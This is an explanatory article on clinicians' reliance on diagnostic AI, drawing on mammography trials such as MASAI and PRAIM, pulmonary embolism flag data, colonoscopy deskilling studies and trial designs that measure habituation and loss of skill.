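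Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015) studied digital mammography, which had replaced film, in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with computer-aided detection software and 129,807 read without it (The ASCO Post, *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*). The readers were 271 radiologists at 66 facilities (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening*, 2015). Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it (also cited in *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*).

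*Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography* (England and Jiang, 2015) reports that radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without the software had lower sensitivity when they used it. This comparison removes differences between radiologists, but not differences between their patients. Sensitivity may have been lower because mammograms without marks reassured the radiologists, as seems to have happened in the eye-tracking experiment.

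These studies tested whether the software helped radiologists read mammograms. A hospital may also want to know whether software can replace a second radiologist. A randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, concluded that one radiologist with the software could be an alternative to two. Researchers have since tested newer algorithms in Sweden and Germany, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram.

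### MASAI and PRAIM

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without an algorithm. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) places the four trial sites in southwest Sweden. According to Lund University, the algorithm sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious findings. It gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score as they read, along with marks on mammograms that scored 8 or more. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without the algorithm.

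*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, describes PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists that used a different mode. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software tagged more than half of them as normal, and the radiologists saw the tag in their list before they started reading. A "safety net" covered the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist read these without help, and if she called one normal, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. The normal tag therefore works like concurrent reading, and the safety net works like second reading.

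The two studies had these results, with the PRAIM figures adjusted for differences between the groups:

| | MASAI, with algorithm | MASAI, without | PRAIM, with algorithm | PRAIM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 22 | 20 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – | not compared | – |

*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the MASAI figures. The recall rates come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which 1.5% of each group had a false alarm.

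Because MASAI assigned women to groups at random, the new arrangement is very probably the reason more cancers were detected. But that arrangement changed how many radiologists read a mammogram, whether they knew its risk score, and whether they saw marks on it. The trial can't show how much each change contributed. For example, a radiologist who knows that a mammogram has the highest risk score may examine it more carefully even if nothing on it is marked.

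The trial's final results cover interval cancers, which show what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the algorithm and 1.76 without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial showed that interval cancers were at most 20% more common with the algorithm, which was the limit the researchers had set.

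Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success. With about 53,000 women in each group, screening with the algorithm found about 74 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared. Many of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may help those women. Some might never have caused harm. MASAI wasn't designed to measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

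PRAIM raises the same concern. Of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that don't always become invasive. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

PRAIM wasn't randomised, and radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the software. Some used it to read the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the new software at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. The group with the algorithm therefore contained too many healthy women. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this based on the algorithm's tag and which radiologists had read each mammogram.

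The adjustment reversed the difference in recall rates. The unadjusted rate was 44.5 women per 1,000 in the group with the algorithm and 38.4 in the other, but the adjusted rate was slightly lower with the algorithm. Several checks supported the adjustment, including a test with a fictitious intervention that showed almost no effect, as expected. Even so, the claim that PRAIM found more cancers without more recalls depends on a statistical model in a way that MASAI's main results do not. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

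PRAIM gives a closer view of the algorithm's own contribution because the software recorded every alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right, so the rejections could reflect either good judgment or under-reliance on the software. The researchers plan to find out after two to three years of follow-up.

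Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the mammograms tagged as normal. They spent an average of 39 seconds on these mammograms and 67 seconds on the others. The software couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the tag and how much from the images being easier. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls. This assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining mammograms in the same way.

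The safety net in PRAIM interrupted radiologists far less often than the old software, which had marked most normal mammograms in the 2003 experiment. It showed alerts for only 0.9% of women, and nearly one in five of the alerts that radiologists accepted led to a cancer diagnosis. This probably helps explain the better results. The German setting may also have helped, because a group of radiologists there discusses every suspicious mammogram before anyone recalls the woman, and can discard false alarms.

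### Five years of flags for blood clots

Hospital records can show how physicians' reliance on an algorithm changes over several years. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues examined 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, signed by 389 radiologists at eight sites. The sites introduced an algorithm between August 2019 and July 2022, and 62,915 of the scans came after its introduction.

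When the algorithm detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. Nearly all alerts arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so a system intended for triage served mostly as an aid to concurrent reading. The hospital would not have known this from the product's description.

Radiologists agreed with 97% of the algorithm's negative results and 84% of its flags. As mentioned earlier, they rejected 30% of flags in the first year but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the algorithm was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it properly. Both explanations fit the same numbers, as this invented example with 100 flags per year shows:

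| | Flags that are right | Rejected in year one | Rejected in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 88 | 12 wrong flags and 18 right ones | 12 wrong flags |
| Growing over-reliance | 70 | 30 wrong flags | 12 wrong flags |

In the first case, the radiologists stop rejecting 18 correct flags and make no additional mistakes. In the second, they start accepting 18 false flags, and patients may receive blood thinners they don't need. The records can't distinguish the two cases because they contain only the algorithm's result and the radiologist's, with no independent check of which flags were right. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add a third possibility, that fear of liability makes radiologists reluctant to contradict a flag. The software's interface also changed during the study.

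Rejection rates varied widely among radiologists. The median share of flags rejected fell from about 20% to zero. Among the most sceptical radiologists (the 95th percentile), it fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have deferred too much at first and later returned to more independent judgment.

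Some of this variation is probably chance. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, and the algorithm flagged about 11% of scans, so she would see about seven flags a year. Even if she tended to reject 16% of them, she would have a 30% chance of rejecting none in a given year.

A radiologist's rejection rate is also a poor measure of how carefully she checks the algorithm's flags. The software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the picture in the alert. Groups that did so for about 8% and about 45% of flags both agreed with the algorithm 81% of the time, while a group that did so for 26% agreed 91% of the time. Some radiologists may reject flags because they ignore the software, and others because they examine its evidence closely.

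Later scans provide a partial check on radiologists' decisions to reject the algorithm's flags. Some patients were scanned again within 30 days of a scan with a rejected flag. In 65% of these cases, the radiologist and the algorithm agreed that the second scan showed no clot, and in 31% they agreed that it showed one. But the percentages seem to come from only 26 patients, whose doctors presumably had a reason to scan them again, and a clot on the second scan may have been new.

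Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also report that each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled after the algorithm was introduced. The time from order to diagnosis and patients' death rates hardly changed, and the share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot stayed at about 10%. They suggest that the algorithm improved the workflow, but acknowledge that changes in staffing could explain the higher numbers. They have not yet estimated the algorithm's causal effect, but plan to do so using the different dates on which the sites introduced it.

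### Do physicians lose skills they no longer use?

Physicians who rely on an algorithm may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the physician finds at least one adenoma.

Software that marks possible growths on the screen clearly improves detection while it is running. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, in which the software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

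A Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies that physicians performed without the software before and after its introduction. According to Life.hu, a Hungarian news site, the study covered 1,443 such examinations, and physicians found adenomas in 28.4% of those done before and 22.4% of those done after. If about half of the examinations came from each period, the 6-point drop has a margin of error of between 4 and 5 points. The real uncertainty is greater, because each physician probably performed many of the examinations.

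A drop of this size is unlikely to be pure chance, but a comparison of two periods can't show that the software caused it. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or physicians may have been busier. Physicians may also have used the software only for some kinds of patients, which would change who was examined without it.

A Norwegian study published in 2026 found no significant change in either direction. According to Life.hu, it followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies. The larger number of examinations makes its average more precise, and following a known group of physicians reduces the risk that a change in staff will be mistaken for a change in skill. But 13 physicians is a small group. If three lost 10 percentage points and the other ten lost nothing, the average would fall by only 2.3 points, which the study could easily have missed.

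The two results don't necessarily conflict. Physicians may lose skill in some hospitals and not in others, depending on how often they use the software and how much they practise without it. For now, the Polish study is a good reason to measure how physicians perform without the software, but not strong evidence that they will inevitably lose skill.

How much a loss of skill would matter depends on how often physicians work without the software. Suppose the software adds 9 points to the detection rate when it is on, but using it lowers unaided detection by 6 points. Patients would be better off on average if physicians had the software in more than 40% of examinations. A hospital that uses it for almost everyone would therefore gain even with some loss of skill, but its physicians would detect less than they used to if the system broke down or they moved to a clinic without it.

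### Why repeated exposure changes what a trial measures

Most trials treat an algorithm like a drug, as if its effect were the same on the hundredth patient as on the first. But the algorithm affects patients through the physician, who remembers earlier cases. In their review of 274 randomised trials, Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 took account of such changes in behaviour. They propose measuring four effects, which this invented example illustrates. It shows how many of 100 decisions physicians with different histories would get right at the end of a year:

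| Physician's history | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never had the algorithm | 80 |
| Has it now for the first time | 86 |
| Has had it all year | 83 |
| Had it all year but has just lost it | 77 |

The immediate effect is the gain from having the algorithm for the first time, 86 − 80 = 6. The habituation effect is the difference a year of use makes while the algorithm is still available, 83 − 86 = −3. These two effects add up to the global effect, 83 − 80 = 3. The skilling effect compares physicians who have just lost the algorithm with those who never had it, 77 − 80 = −3. A negative value means that the physicians who had the algorithm have lost skill.

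A one-day experiment would measure only the gain of 6. A year-long trial comparing physicians who always have the algorithm with physicians who never do would measure the gain of 3, but would not show that the benefit had halved or that unaided decisions had got worse. The hospital might then miss a chance to restore the original benefit, for example with further training.

Trials that randomise patients have another problem. A physician who has the algorithm for every second patient gets only half the exposure she would have in routine use, and using it may also influence the decisions she makes without it.

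Wang and Baiocchi calculate how far this can distort a result. In one of their models, physicians agree with the algorithm more often the more they use it, whether it is right or wrong. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time and full exposure eventually raises agreement by 20 percentage points, accuracy rises by 16 points, because the algorithm is usually right. A trial that gives physicians half that exposure captures only 8 of those points, however long it runs. If physicians instead grow tired of false alarms and start to ignore the algorithm, the trial overestimates its long-term benefit.

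The breast screening studies may have a related weakness. In PRAIM, the same radiologist typically read mammograms for both groups. If using the algorithm had made radiologists less attentive when reading without it, the control group would have done worse and the algorithm would have looked better than it was. MASAI randomised women, not radiologists, so the same could have happened there if radiologists read for both groups. Neither study shows that this happened. Eisemann and colleagues caution that their data come from an early learning phase and that radiologists may behave differently later.

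Wang and Baiocchi suggest measuring all four effects by randomising physicians to different schedules. Some always have the algorithm, some never do, and others start or stop using it at different times. Physicians who have just started show the immediate effect, and those who have just stopped show any loss of skill. In simulations of growing agreement, the design needed more than about 175 physicians to estimate the global effect better than randomising individual decisions when past use had a strong influence, and more than about 830 when the influence was half as strong. The design also assumes that the algorithm doesn't change during the trial and that physicians don't influence one another, which is hard to ensure in a shared reading room.

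### What a hospital should record

A hospital can look for changes without running a trial if it keeps the right records. It needs the algorithm's output for every patient, including those whose physician didn't see it. Wang and Baiocchi point out that software can run in the background and store what it would have recommended. The hospital also needs to record who made the decision, whether and when the output appeared, what the physician decided, and any opinion she gave before seeing the output.

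A software update can change the results even if physicians behave as before. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an algorithm that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but showed no improvement for interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, such an update would change which women had two radiologists read their mammograms, even with the rule unchanged. During PRAIM, the software went through ten updates, and its developers replaced the underlying models three times.

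An algorithm can also perform poorly from the start in a new hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test of a sepsis algorithm already in clinical use. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the algorithm would have assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Physicians who rejected much of its output may have been right.

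For this reason, the hospital can't judge physicians by how often they agree with the algorithm. It needs a reference standard for at least a random sample of patients, such as follow-up results or a reading by experts who haven't seen the output. The sample should include patients about whom the physician and the algorithm agreed, since otherwise nobody will discover the mistakes they share. With these data, the hospital can calculate rejection rates separately for right and wrong output, and different problems produce different patterns:

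| Change in behaviour | Wrong output rejected | Right output rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | as often or more often | less often |
| Growing over-reliance | less often | as often or less often |
| Alert fatigue (dismissing alerts out of habit) | more often | more often |

Even a large hospital will notice such changes slowly. Suppose its algorithm produces 1,000 flags a year, of which 100 are wrong. If physicians reject 70% of the wrong flags in one year and 55% in the next, the difference is barely statistically significant, even if experts check every flag. Results for individual physicians will be far less certain, so a hospital might pool several years of data or give every physician the same set of test cases.

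To detect a loss of skill, the hospital also needs regular samples of unaided work. Withholding a useful algorithm from patients for this purpose is hard to justify. For images, the hospital can instead use second reading for a random sample, with the physician recording an opinion before she sees the algorithm's output. Every patient still benefits from the algorithm, and the hospital can use the first opinions to measure how well the physician reads alone. These opinions may slightly understate her skill, since she knows that the algorithm's answer is coming.
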